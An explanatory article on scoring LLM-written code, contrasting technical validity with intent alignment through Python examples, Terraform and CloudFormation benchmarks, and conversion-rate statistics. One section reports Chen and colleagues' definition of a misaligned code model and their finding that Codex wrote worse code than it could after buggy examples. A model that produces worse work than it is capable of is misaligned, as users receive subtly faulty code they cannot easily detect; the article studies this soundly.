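# Technical validity and intent alignment in scoring code written by language models

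## Valid code, correct code and code the user wanted

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, write computer programs from requests in ordinary language. Evaluations of those programs measure two properties. Technical validity is whether the code parses, compiles or deploys. Intent alignment is whether the code does what the person who asked for it wanted. Software tools can easily check the validity of many programs. Intent alignment depends on facts about a person, so researchers have had to find substitutes for that person's judgment, and these vary a good deal in quality.

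### One request, four programs

Suppose a user asks for a Python function with the prompt "Return the unique elements in a list." The user wants the result in ascending order but doesn't say so. Their one test checks that the function returns [-2, 4, 6] for the list [-2, 4, 4, 6, 6]. (The request and the test come from a small benchmark of underspecified tasks that Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) built for *DevIntent*.) The test list is already in order, so a function can pass whether or not it sorts. Here are four functions a model might write.

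| Version | Body of the function | Result on [-2, 4, 4, 6, 6] | Result on [-2, 0, 5, 3, 5, 0, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclosed | `return list(dict.fromkeys(items)` | none | none |
| Once-only | `return [x for x in items if items.count(x) == 1]` | [-2] | [-2] |
| First-appearance | `return list(dict.fromkeys(items))` | [-2, 4, 6] | [-2, 0, 5, 3] |
| Sorted | `return sorted(set(items))` | [-2, 4, 6] | [-2, 0, 3, 5] |

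The unclosed version lacks its last bracket, and Python rejects it before running a line.

The once-only version runs, but it keeps only the values that occur once, so it returns [-2] where the test expects [-2, 4, 6]. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses a nearly identical request, "remove duplicates", and notes that it can mean either keeping one copy of each value or removing every value that has a duplicate. Someone who meant the second would want exactly this function, but it is wrong here because the user's own test rules it out.

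The first-appearance version keeps one copy of each value, in the order the values first appear. It passes the test, but on the longer list it returns [-2, 0, 5, 3] instead of the [-2, 0, 3, 5] the user expected, and no tool has reported the bug. Only the sorted version does what the user wanted.

### The terms

Code has *technical validity* when a tool with no access to the user's request accepts it. The tool may be a parser, compiler, schema validator (which checks that a configuration file has the right fields and kinds of value), deployment engine or proof checker. Three of the four functions parse and run, including the once-only version that fails the test.

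*Functional correctness* means that the code gives the expected results on a given set of tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) argued for this measure over the older practice of comparing generated code with the text of a reference solution, because many differently written programs behave identically. Whether code is functionally correct depends on which tests are used. The first-appearance version is functionally correct on the user's one test, but not when the longer list is added.

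Benchmarks usually report functional correctness as pass@1, the expected share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. More generally, pass@k is the expected share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. Chen and colleagues estimate it by generating n ≥ k attempts per problem, counting the c that pass, and averaging 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) over the problems. The fraction is the chance that none of k attempts drawn from the n passes. Both metrics miss errors that the tests don't cover. A model that wrote the first-appearance version every time would score 100% on the user's test, but 0% if the tests also included the longer list.

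A *specification* is a written or formal statement of what the code must do. For the list function, it might require that every value in the input appear exactly once in the output and that no other value appear. Lahiri counts tests as partial specifications and distinguishes specification from verification, which means checking code against the specification. Tests check a finite number of inputs, whereas a proof covers all of them. But even a sound proof that the first-appearance version meets the specification above for every possible list would not make the function return a sorted list, because the specification doesn't mention order.

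*Intent* is what the user wanted the code to do, including requirements the user never stated. Evaluators can't give intent to a computer directly, so they use an *intent check*, which is any procedure that stands in for the user's judgment. The check can use a policy file, a reference output, a human reviewer, or tests hidden from the model while it writes the code. Evaluators can then report a conversion rate, the share of valid outputs that also pass the intent check.

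In the example, the longer list can serve as a hidden test, and it catches the first-appearance version. However, code can pass this intent check and still not do what the user wanted. For instance, `sorted(set(items), key=str)` returns the right answer on both lists, but it sorts the values as text rather than as numbers. Given [9, 10], it returns [10, 9], because the character 1 comes before the character 9.

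### Why a validator needs only the code

A Python parser checks a program's text against the language's grammar. The result doesn't depend on who asked for the program or what they wanted it to do.

Some validity tools, such as deployment engines, depend on the state of the target computer as well as the program's text, but they make no use of the user's request. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the task of installing the Python package numpy system-wide using Ansible, a language for configuring remote computers. Debian Linux requires its own package manager for this, but many model-written programs used Python's installer, pip, on every machine. Such a program can parse and then fail on a Debian machine.

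The code, the request and a test aren't enough to determine whether the code does what the user wanted. Two users might ask for unique elements in the same words and supply the same test, though one wants ascending order and the other wants order of first appearance. If the model returns the first-appearance version to both, a scoring tool must give both the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them, even if the tool uses the request and the test as well as the code.

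Councilman and colleagues explain this using sets. Let *U* be the set of programs that the user would accept. It normally has many members, since a ten-line loop could do the same job as `sorted(set(items))`. A program *p* is correct if and only if *p* ∈ *U*, but there is no direct way to test this, because only the user knows *U* and the user may not be able to read code. Given a suitable specification *s*, a computer can test whether *p* belongs to ⟦*s*⟧, the set of programs that satisfy *s*. If *s* describes the intent well, ⟦*s*⟧ should contain all of *U* and probably some other programs. The first-appearance version is one of those others. This containment is an assumption, and a careless specification can break it. For example, a specification that required the order of first appearance would exclude the function the user wanted.

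Some unstated requirements can be inferred. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system for auditing coding benchmarks, separates the requirements that a prompt states from those that follow from the prompt together with the documented behaviour of the existing code. If the user's project had a documented rule that all list functions return sorted output, a careful programmer could work out what to do. The bare request comes with no such project, so somebody has to ask the user or write a hidden test based on a guess about what the user wanted. Lahiri, working from formal methods, also concludes that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct.

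### Aligned outputs and aligned models

*Alignment* can describe code or the model that wrote it. Code is aligned when it does what the user wanted. Chen and colleagues, following earlier safety research, call a model "intent aligned" when it "intends to do what the user wants". Either kind of alignment can occur without the other. A model that is trying to help may guess the wrong sort order, and a model that merely continues familiar patterns may happen to produce the code the user wanted, such as `sorted(set(items))`.

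Chen and colleagues introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained further on public code, and in an appendix on alignment they were wary of attributing intentions to such a model. Codex learned to predict the next piece of text, so they thought it better described as "trying" to continue the prompt in the manner of its training data than as "trying" to be helpful. They therefore replaced intention with conditions that an experiment could test. A model is misaligned if it produces output B where the user would prefer output A, and it can both produce A and distinguish situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B.

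"Capable" is meant broadly here. A model counts as capable if a better prompt or a small amount of further training can bring out the ability, or if the model can already do some other task that requires it. A model without the ability is incompetent rather than misaligned. Chen and colleagues offered these as sufficient conditions for misalignment, and acknowledged that the definition had problems they did not resolve.

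In the list example, the model writes the first-appearance version, though it could surely have written the sorted one. A user who wanted first-appearance order would have sent exactly the same request and test, so the model could not tell the two situations apart. The output misses the user's intent, but the definition gives no grounds for calling the model misaligned. If the user had typed "sorted" and received the same code, there would at least be reason to investigate.

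The experiment accompanying the definition used 158 short Python problems. For 30 of them, the researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug of the kind that often lets code run normally but return a wrong answer, such as an off-by-one error. They put three worked examples in front of each new problem, either all correct or all subtly buggy. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples. The gap was larger for larger models, and a comment telling the model to write correct code regardless helped only a little.

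The same model wrote better code after clean examples, so it was capable of better code. The condition about distinguishing situations has weaker support, because Chen and colleagues assumed but did not test that a little fine-tuning would teach Codex to detect the instruction. They also considered whether the buggy examples had simply confused the model, which would make the result a failure of robustness, but they doubted that this explained much because public code contains so many such bugs.

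They expected the problem to persist and perhaps worsen as models grew. Later evidence is mixed, and none of the studies closely repeats the original. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to complete lines that had once contained real bugs, given the code before each line. GPT-4 completed 12.27% of these lines correctly, compared with 29.85% for ordinary code, and on average 44.44% of the models' bugs matched the historical bug exactly. Because the prompts stopped before the faulty line, memorised training data may explain the matches better than imitation of the prompt.

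A security review, *SoK* (2025), comes closer to the Codex set-up. It gave six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, either vulnerable functions or patched versions of the same functions. The vulnerable code produced no statistically significant rise in vulnerabilities in the models' output. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi (2026) ran 660 trials of the agent Claude Code on cleaner and messier versions of the same repositories and found no change in the pass rate. Trivedi works for SonarSource, which sells code-analysis tools, and so had no commercial interest in a null result. However, the study tested messy code, which is not necessarily buggy. It seems safest to apply the 2021 finding only to the models of 2021.

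### What one failed check leaves open

Suppose a model is asked to remove duplicates from a list and keeps the items in order of first appearance, but the hidden test expects a sorted list. The model may have interpreted the request as asking for order of first appearance. It may have lacked the skill to remove duplicates and sort in one function, which is hard to believe for a task this small but not for a larger program. Or it may have had information that the user more likely wanted a sorted list but, in whatever sense this applies to a language model, not tried to provide one. All three explanations can lead to the same code, and the test checks only the code, so its result can't show which explanation is right.

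Cognitive scientists have long addressed this problem by distinguishing competence from performance, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) applies the distinction to language models. Competence is the underlying capacity, and performance is how that capacity shows on one occasion, under particular constraints. A child may fail a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs because the wording of the question confused her. A single test result, pass or fail, does not prove whether the capacity is present.

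The three explanations may also be too tidy. *IntentCoding* (2026) includes a case in which DeepSeek-Coder, a code-writing model, handled a request about even numbers. The code first checked whether n was even, which looks like understanding, but then started a loop at 1 instead of 2. A language model chooses each piece of text by scoring the candidates. Including the user's request in the prompt raised the score for the correct "2" from 0.242 to 0.359, but "1" still scored higher, so neither "misunderstood" nor "did not try" describes the error well.

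Further runs can help narrow down the cause of a failure. If the model sorts correctly once the user states the order, it had the skill. If it is asked before coding what the result should look like and names the wrong order, a misreading becomes more likely. Repeated attempts help distinguish an occasional error from a consistent one. In the Codex experiment, the evidence for capability likewise came from comparing prompts, and no single failure could have provided it.

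Records of real conversations provide more evidence about why code failed than a failed test does, but people reading them still often disagree about the cause. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, and distinguished misread intent, violation of a stated constraint and faulty implementation. Two researchers independently labelled 100 episodes from records that quoted the exchange. They agreed exactly on the form of the failure 79% of the time and on its cause 65%.

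## How infrastructure code is scored in two stages

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) rent out servers, databases, networks and message queues. A company can set these up by hand on a website, or it can describe them in files and have a tool create them. Such files are called infrastructure as code. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of code, notes that teams can review the files and track versions of them like any other software. The most widely adopted tool is Terraform. Its users write files in a language called HCL to describe what should exist, and Terraform works out how to create it. Each item in a file is called a resource and has a type, such as `aws_sqs_queue` for a message queue, and attributes that configure it. Attributes can also link resources, for example by naming the network that a server should join.

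The *IaC-Eval* benchmark (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2024) scores infrastructure code in two stages, without deploying it. Terraform first checks whether it can turn the code into a plan, and a policy then checks whether the plan contains what the user asked for. Infrastructure code creates resources in a cloud account, so a test can't just compare a returned value with the right answer, as it can for a Python function. The benchmark avoids deployment because even a simple configuration can take minutes or hours to deploy. Kon, Liu and colleagues add that a successful deployment doesn't show that the user got what they wanted.

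### From request to plan

The 458 requests for AWS infrastructure in IaC-Eval took more than 1,720 hours to compile. Each comes with a policy and one example of a correct configuration, but the model being tested is not given either.

Suppose the request is "Create a message queue that keeps messages for one day." (This example is an illustration and doesn't come from the benchmark.) A model might answer with this:

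```hcl
provider "aws" {
  region = "us-east-1"
}

resource "aws_sqs_queue" "orders" {
  message_retention_seconds = 86400
}
```

The command `terraform init` prepares the working folder and downloads the AWS provider, a plug-in that connects Terraform to AWS. The provider includes a schema, which lists every type of resource and the arguments each type accepts. Code with an unclosed bracket can fail at this point.

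Next, `terraform plan` checks the code against the schema and lists what Terraform would create, change or delete. If the model had written `retention_days = 1`, the command would have failed, because queues have no such argument. It would also have failed if the code had referred to an undeclared resource.

If the model had written 1440, the number of minutes in a day, Terraform would have planned a queue that deletes messages after 24 minutes, because the argument is in seconds and accepts any whole number from 60 to 1,209,600. If the model had left the line out, Terraform would have used the default of four days. `terraform plan` doesn't take the request as input, so it can't flag either mistake.

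A successful plan doesn't guarantee a successful deployment, since planning checks only some of AWS's rules. A plan also sometimes fails because of a problem with the test machine. In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) reran 186 tasks from an updated IaC-Eval and found four that failed at planning under every single-pass method. All four involved code that computes a checksum of a zip file that was missing from the test machine.

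### From plan to verdict

Terraform can export its plan as JSON, a common data format that other programs can read. Google Cloud's *Integrate IaC validation with GitHub Actions* gives the usual order: `terraform init`, then `terraform plan` with the result saved to a file, then conversion to JSON.

Open Policy Agent is a program that evaluates data against rules written in a language called Rego. Companies mostly use it to block risky configurations. The sample policy in ThothCTL's *scan iac*, the documentation for a scanning tool, rejects storage buckets that lack encryption. A rule like that applies to everyone in the company. Kon and colleagues instead wrote a separate policy for each request, setting out what that particular user wanted. For the message queue, a very simple policy could look like this:

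```rego
package intent

default allow := false

allow if {
    some resource in input.planned_values.root_module.resources
    resource.type == "aws_sqs_queue"
    resource.values.message_retention_seconds == 86400
}
```

The intent check returns `false` unless the plan contains at least one queue that keeps messages for 86,400 seconds. The version with 1440 is a *false pass*, meaning that it passes Terraform's validity check but fails the intent check.

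This policy would accept a configuration that also started twenty expensive servers, because it only checks for a suitable queue. It can also reject good code. Terraform lets users bundle resources into reusable modules, and it lists a module's contents in a different part of the plan, which the policy doesn't check. A model that put a suitable queue in a module would therefore fail.

The benchmark's real policies average 37.5 lines, and the longest has 205. They specify which resources must be present, how those resources depend on one another, and which attribute values are acceptable. One request asks for a database proxy (a component that shares database connections) with a connection time limit. AWS treats the limit as optional, but the user mentioned it, so the policy requires a value between 1,800 and 3,600 seconds. The request also asks for daily backups, but for these the policy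 only requires the code to set a preferred backup time.

Kon and colleagues deliberately left some checks loose because specifying every linked resource would have taken too long. For example, the proxy needs a role that sets its permissions. The policy checks that the role exists and that its list of permissions isn't empty, but it doesn't check which permissions are listed. A proxy with the wrong permissions could therefore pass both stages.

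Simpler intent checks did much worse. Kon and colleagues tried BLEU and CodeBERTScore, which measure how closely the code resembles a reference answer, and found that both often gave similar scores to correct and incorrect configurations. They also asked GPT-4 to judge the code, but only about 10% to 30% of the configurations it called correct satisfied the policy.

GPT-4 was also the best of the eight models at writing the code, with a pass@1 of 19.36%. It scored 86.6% on EvalPlus, a benchmark of short Python problems.

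### Live deployment in DPIaC-Eval

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, thought that a benchmark should deploy the code. Their benchmark, DPIaC-Eval, has 153 tasks for CloudFormation, AWS's own infrastructure language. They chose CloudFormation over Terraform because a failed Terraform deployment can leave half-built resources behind, while AWS groups everything a CloudFormation template creates into a "stack", and deleting the stack removes those resources.

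Each template goes through three validity checks. A program called yamllint checks the format, such as indentation and quotation marks. Another, cfn-lint, checks the template against CloudFormation's schema. AWS then tries to build the infrastructure in an otherwise empty test account.

Of the templates that passed the format and schema checks, 42.7% failed to deploy in the live test. For example, an out-of-date machine image can have an identifier that passes the schema check but no longer works when AWS tries to start a server from the image.

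Deployment can also fail for reasons largely unrelated to misreading the request. The most common error, at about 15% of the total, was declaring a parameter without giving it a value. Zhang and colleagues observed that models sometimes did this deliberately when the prompt left out a detail, such as the email address for notifications. A template with a missing value doesn't deploy, even though many users would rather fill in the address themselves than have the model invent one.

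In a separate intent check, a cloud engineer randomly sampled 51 tasks and listed the resources and attributes each one required, and the researchers compared the models' templates with those lists. The models had been allowed to revise their work after errors, and the researchers used the last template for each task, whether or not it had deployed. IaC-Eval, by contrast, checks code against the policy only after a successful plan.

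Averaged over six models, 58.8% of templates had all the required resources, 40.5% had all the required attributes, and 25.2% had both. So about 15% of templates passed the attribute check while lacking a required resource. A missing resource can't have the right attributes, so the attribute rules probably apply only to resources that are present, and a template with no database would satisfy a rule about databases. If so, the 40.5% means little without the resource check.

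### The errors in GPT-4o's code

In *IaC Generation with LLMs*, Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025) repaired many of the IaC-Eval benchmark's policies and example configurations, then gave all 458 of its requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o and classified the errors. They used a program that imitates AWS on a local machine.

GPT-4o's code failed technical validation on 288 requests, passed it but failed the policy on 46, and passed both on 124.

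The 288 invalid scripts produced 774 logged errors, and 94.5% of these were schema errors, where the code broke the provider's rules about resources and arguments. The percentage counts errors, so a script with several mistakes counts several times (the worst had 17). Only 12 were syntax errors. GPT-4o could write grammatical HCL, but it often used arguments that the provider doesn't support or left out ones that it requires.

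Nekrasov and colleagues searched the AWS provider's change logs from 2017 to 2025 to check whether the unsupported arguments were real ones that the provider had since dropped. Of 326 errors involving unsupported arguments, they traced 17 to deprecated arguments and attributed the other 309 to hallucination. They treated an argument as invented if the logs didn't record its deprecation, so the 309 may include real arguments that GPT-4o attached to the wrong resource.

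The first author compared each script that failed the policy with its request and labelled the cause of the failure, and two colleagues reviewed the labels. In the last column below, only the reason about deprecation comes from the paper's case notes, and the others are general.

| Intent error | Number | Share | Why Terraform can accept the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource doesn't match the request | 14 | 33.3% | The resource exists and its arguments are valid |
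| Necessary resource is missing | 12 | 28.6% | Nothing else in the code refers to it |
| Resource is outdated | 10 | 23.8% | Deprecated resources keep working for a while before removal |
| Right resource, wrong configuration | 6 | 14.3% | The setting is optional, or its value is a permitted one |

These numbers add up to 42, although 46 scripts failed the policy. With so few cases, moving one error to another row changes the shares by more than two percentage points. It is also debatable whether the row for outdated resources measures intent, since a deprecated resource may well build what the user asked for today, even though it will cause trouble later.

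The 46 failures are also an incomplete count of the scripts that missed the user's intent, because the policy never checked the 288 invalid scripts, and some of those surely had the wrong resources too. Fixing their schema errors would send more code to the policy and could raise the number of intent failures.

Jouini found this pattern when comparing GPT-4o with the later GPT-5.4. Jouini's version of the benchmark also runs `terraform validate`, a separate command that checks code without making a plan, so code can fail at three points.

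| Model | Failed `validate` | Failed `plan` | Failed policy | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76 | 15 | 18 | 77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 14 | 28 | 116 |

GPT-5.4 failed the policy on ten more tasks than GPT-4o, even though it passed everything on 39 more. Jouini calls this "failure promotion". A rise in policy failures therefore doesn't by itself mean that a model has become worse at following requests.

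### Request 210: serverless or three brokers

Nekrasov and colleagues describe two of GPT-4o's intent failures in detail. Request 210 reads: "Create a serverless MSK cluster with 3 broker nodes in us-east-1." MSK is AWS's managed version of Kafka, which passes streams of messages between programs. Brokers are the servers that store and deliver those messages. The customer chooses how many brokers to run in an ordinary cluster, but AWS handles this in a serverless one.

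GPT-4o wrote an ordinary `aws_msk_cluster`, but the policy required an `aws_msk_serverless_cluster`. Terraform would accept a properly configured `aws_msk_cluster`, because both types are in the provider's schema and only the request specified that the cluster should be serverless.

Nekrasov and colleagues count this as a failure to choose the right resource for the context, and suggest that GPT-4o may have defaulted to the more common of two similar types. But the request is contradictory. The properties AWS lists for a serverless cluster cover its name, tags, network and client login method, and don't include the number of brokers. Neither do the Terraform arguments on pkg.go.dev, a site that documents software packages. The ordinary cluster does have such a setting, according to the documentation for Pulumi, another infrastructure tool.

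GPT-4o may have chosen the only cluster type that lets a user set the number of brokers because the request specified "3 broker nodes". If it had tried to satisfy both halves of the request by adding a broker count to a serverless cluster, Terraform would have rejected the unsupported argument, and the result would have been recorded as a schema error.

The policy resolves the conflict in favour of "serverless". That is a sensible guess, since the word describes the whole cluster and a user could have added the broker count without knowing that it doesn't apply. But a careful engineer would have asked the user, and a model that did so would have failed because IaC-Eval scores only the code.

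### Request 27: a setting left at its default

Request 27 is for a "WebServer environment" in Elastic Beanstalk, an AWS service that runs customers' applications. It also includes names for the application and two related resources. An Elastic Beanstalk environment belongs to either the WebServer tier, which handles requests from the web, or the Worker tier, which handles background jobs.

GPT-4o created the environment with the right names but left out the line `tier = "WebServer"`. Terraform accepted the code because the argument is optional. The policy rejected it, and Nekrasov and colleagues classified the result as a misconfiguration. They suggest that GPT-4o omitted the setting because such details are rarer in its training data than the basic pattern for creating a resource.

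However, an environment with no stated tier still becomes a web server. Two republished copies of the provider's documentation, OpenFabr's *elastic beanstalk environment* and Koding's *aws_elastic_beanstalk_environment*, list WebServer as the default. On this point, GPT-4o's code would probably have built what the user asked for. If nothing else was wrong with the code, this was a *false failure*, meaning that the intent check rejected output that met the user's intent.

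This mistake is easy to make when writing a policy. A Terraform plan lists the settings the model wrote separately from the values Terraform is expected to apply. A policy that checks the written settings for the tier won't find it, but one that checks the expected values should find "WebServer" if the provider fills in the default during planning. The rejection suggests that the policy for request 27 checked the written settings.

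Deploying the code might not have prevented the error. DPIaC-Eval deploys its templates, but it checks attributes by comparing the template with the engineer's list. If the list required an explicit tier, a working web server environment could fail that comparison in the same way.

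## Measuring how often valid code is also what the user wanted

Like IaC-Eval, any evaluation with a first gate and an intent check sorts attempts into three groups: those that fail the gate, those that pass it but fail the intent check (false passes), and those that pass both. The gate can be a validator, a set of visible tests or a proof checker. Published rates differ mainly in which groups they count and what they divide by.

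### Four rates from three counts

Let *N* be the number of attempts, *V* the number that pass the first gate, and *I* the number that pass both the gate and the intent check. The last column below uses the counts that Nekrasov and colleagues published for GPT-4o's Terraform code.

| Rate | Formula | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Validity rate, *v* | *V*/*N* | 170/458 = 37.1% |
| Conversion rate, *c* | *I*/*V* | 124/170 = 72.9% |
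| Overall success rate | *I*/*N* = *vc* | 124/458 = 27.1% |
| False passes as a share of all attempts | (*V* − *I*)/*N* = *v*(1 − *c*) | 46/458 = 10.0% |

Two models with the same overall success rate can have different numbers of false passes. A model with *v* = 30% and *c* = 100% succeeds on 30% of attempts, and so does a model with *v* = 60% and *c* = 50%. But on another 30% of attempts, the second model produces code that passes the gate but isn't what the user wanted.

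The conversion rate covers only code that passed the gate, so 72.9% isn't an estimate of how often GPT-4o understands a request.

### One rate under many names

Nekrasov and colleagues call *c* the "transition rate" from technical to intent validation. Most other studies report 1 − *c*, the share of gate-passing outputs that fail the intent check. One example is the Intent Violation Rate of Haing and colleagues, which uses the user's stated test as the gate. In *Passing Tests, Missing Semantics*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this share the conditional false-pass proportion and measure it on data-processing programs that a model wrote together with tests for them. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measure how often programs with machine-checked proofs fail hidden tests. The share also appears in *SWE-Gate* (2026), a benchmark of software repairs, and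 in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026), which tests agents on data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office.

| Source | Name of the measure | First gate | Intent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nekrasov and colleagues | Transition rate (this one is *c*) | Terraform accepts the code | Policy for each request |
| Haing and colleagues | Intent Violation Rate | The stated test | Hidden tests of unstated requirements |
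| Liu and colleagues | Conditional false-pass proportion | Tests the model wrote | Match with a reference output |
| Vempaty and colleagues | Failure rate of fully verified programs | Proof checker, plus visible examples | Hidden tests |
| *SWE-Gate* | Hidden Failure Rate | Functional tests | Separate tests of constraints on the repair |
| *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* | Silent-error rate | The program runs | The correct statistic |

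The reported values range from 11.48% on one of Vempaty and colleagues' benchmarks to 34.3% (221 of 644 repairs) in *SWE-Gate* and 100% in Liu and colleagues' study. The studies used different tasks, models and intent checks, and even if all of those were the same, the choice of gate would change the result. The values therefore don't show that proofs are three times as trustworthy as functional tests.

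Suppose a model writes 100 functions, of which 90 run and 60 also pass a visible test. Only 45 do what the user wanted, and all 45 are among those 60. Half of the passing functions are wrong if the gate is "the function runs", and a quarter are wrong if the gate is the visible test. A stricter gate doesn't always raise *c*, the share of passing functions that do what the user wanted. Adding a check raises *c* only if the code the user wanted passes that check more often than the other code does. A rule about indentation might reject good and bad functions equally often and leave *c* unchanged.

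Some measures with similar names have a different denominator. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) ran coding agents five times on each of 50 tasks and reports a "silent semantic failure rate" of 68% for GPT-5. This is the share of failed runs that came from tasks where the agent submitted an answer all five times and never succeeded. There were 19 such tasks, or 95 runs, which implies about 140 failures in 250 runs. If submitting an answer is the first gate, 1 − *c* was between 46% and 56%, depending on how many of the other 45 failed runs ended in a submission.

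The Eurostat study uses "conversion rate" differently, to mean the share of retried runs that ended in an exact answer. The rate was 70% (14 of 20) when the model saw diagnostics from the failed run and 67% (10 of 15) when it retried without them. But only 13 of the 15 retries without diagnostics produced a program that ran. Counting only the programs that ran gives 70% with diagnostics and 77% without.

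### Pooled rates and per-problem averages

When a model makes several attempts at each problem, there are two ways to calculate 1 − *c*. Suppose it makes five attempts at each of two problems. On the first, all five attempts pass the visible test and none violates the user's intent. On the second, only one attempt passes, and it violates the user's intent. Pooling the six passing attempts gives one violation in six, or 17%. Averaging the two problems' violation rates, 0% and 100%, gives 50%.

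The pooled figure describes a passing program picked at random, while the average describes a problem picked at random. Pooling gives more weight to problems the model passes often, which tend to be easy. Averaging gives a problem with one passing attempt as much weight as a problem with five, so a single output can change the result a lot. Both methods leave out problems with no passing attempts, because the rate there would be 0/0.

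Haing and colleagues average over problems. This choice makes little difference in their data because nearly every attempt passed the stated test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed it on 14 of 245 attempts. Ten of those failures came from two problems that it never passed, which the average therefore omits. On a harder benchmark, the two methods could give very different figures.

Vempaty and colleagues point out that pooling and averaging give the same success rate if every problem gets the same number of attempts. This is also true of false passes as a share of all attempts, but not of the conversion rate, because the number of attempts that pass the gate still varies from problem to problem.

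### More valid code can mean more false passes

Suppose a model receives 100 requests and its conversion rate is 75%. If 40 of its programs pass the gate, 30 do what the user wanted and 10 are false passes. If a better version gets 80 through at the same rate, both numbers double, to 60 programs that do what the user wanted and 20 false passes, which look finished but are wrong.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the cost of a false pass. Say that a success is worth *b* to the user, a false pass costs *k*, and a rejected program costs nothing. The average value of an attempt is then

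*v*[*cb* − (1 − *c*)*k*].

When *c* is 75%, the part in brackets is positive as long as *k* is less than 3*b*, so raising *v* helps. If a false pass does more damage than that, raising *v* makes the user worse off even though the overall success rate goes up. A queue that deletes a company's messages after 24 minutes might do that much damage.

In an extreme case, Liu and colleagues found that 22 of 30 programs passed their own tests without revision, and 29 and 30 passed under two revision methods. None of the programs matched the reference output, so false passes remained 100% of all passes while their number rose from 22 to 30. In Nekrasov and colleagues' Terraform experiments, false passes rose from 46 to 100 while the conversion rate stayed at about 73%.

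If *v* doubles, the number of false passes falls only if 1 − *c* falls by more than half. In the Eurostat study, the silent-error rate was 33.3% in one set-up and 23.3% in another that let the model repair failed programs. But the number of programs that ran rose from 69 to 90, so silent errors fell only from 23 to 21.

The choice of denominator can also reverse a comparison between benchmarks. Vempaty and colleagues found that 11.48% of verified programs failed hidden tests on the MBPP-Rust benchmark, compared with 14.82% on part of the VeriContest benchmark. These failures made up 5.96% and 3.33% of all attempts, respectively. The order reversed because the system produced fully verified programs on 52% of attempts at MBPP-Rust but only 22% on the VeriContest problems.

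### When a method starts to pass harder requests

The conversion rate can also fall when a method improves. Suppose two methods receive the same 100 requests. Method A produces valid code for 40 easy ones, and 32 of those programs do what the user wanted. Method B produces valid code for the same 40 and gets 34 right. It also produces valid code for 40 harder requests and gets 22 right. Method B therefore gets 24 more requests right in total, although its conversion rate is 70%, compared with 80% for Method A.

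| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 40 | 80 |
| As intended | 32 | 56 |
| False passes | 8 | 24 |
| Conversion rate | 80% | 70% |
| Overall success rate | 32% | 56% |

Method B has the lower conversion rate, although it did slightly better on the 40 requests that both methods handled. Its 70% is an average of 85% on those requests and 55% on the harder ones, which don't count towards A's rate because A never got valid code for them. (B's extra false passes still matter. By the formula above, a user should prefer B only if a false pass costs less than 1.5 times what a success is worth.)

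A model can likewise improve while its conversion rate stays the same. If B had got 38 of the easy requests and 26 of the harder ones right, its rate would have been 80%, the same as A's, even though it got six more of the shared requests right than A did.

This effect depends on the newly valid requests being harder to get right, which is plausible but not certain. A request for ten linked resources gives a model more chances both to break the schema and to misread the user. But code might also fail validation only because the provider recently renamed an argument, which is no reason to expect the user's intent to be harder to meet.

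Medical statisticians call the same problem "truncation by death". Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki (2026), in *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework*, describe a trial that measures patients' quality of life after one year, so patients who die before then have no score. If the treatment keeps some very ill patients alive, the treated survivors will include more people in poor health, and their average score may be lower even if the treatment harmed nobody. Randomly assigning the treatment doesn't solve this, because the treatment affects who survives to be measured.

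Scores can be compared fairly only among the "always-survivors", the patients who would live under either treatment. Doctors can't identify them with certainty, since each patient receives only one treatment. Evaluators of code can identify the equivalent group of requests more easily because they can give every request to both methods.

### Comparing the same requests

Nekrasov and colleagues therefore compare intent results only on requests where both methods produced valid code. The table below shows one way the results for methods A and B could overlap.

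| | B as intended | B false pass | B invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A as intended** | 30 | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| **A false pass** | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| **A invalid** | 22 | 18 | 20 | 60 |
| **Total** | 56 | 24 | 20 | 100 |

The four cells at the top left show the 40 shared requests. Both methods got the same 30 right and the same four wrong, so these 34 don't favour either method. The other six are *discordant pairs*, requests that one method got right and the other got wrong. B got four of these right and A got two.

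McNemar's test asks how surprising that split would be if the methods were equally good. Each discordant pair would then be like the toss of a fair coin. With *n*<sub>A</sub> pairs favouring A and *n*<sub>B</sub> favouring B, the test statistic is

χ² = (*n*<sub>B</sub> − *n*<sub>A</sub>)² / (*n*<sub>B</sub> + *n*<sub>A</sub>) = (4 − 2)² / 6 = 0.67.

Comparing this statistic with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom gives a *p*-value of 0.41. Two equally good methods would often produce a split this uneven, so B's lead of 85% to 80% is very weak evidence that it follows intent better. The odds ratio, which is the ratio of the two counts (here 4/2 = 2), measures the size of the difference.

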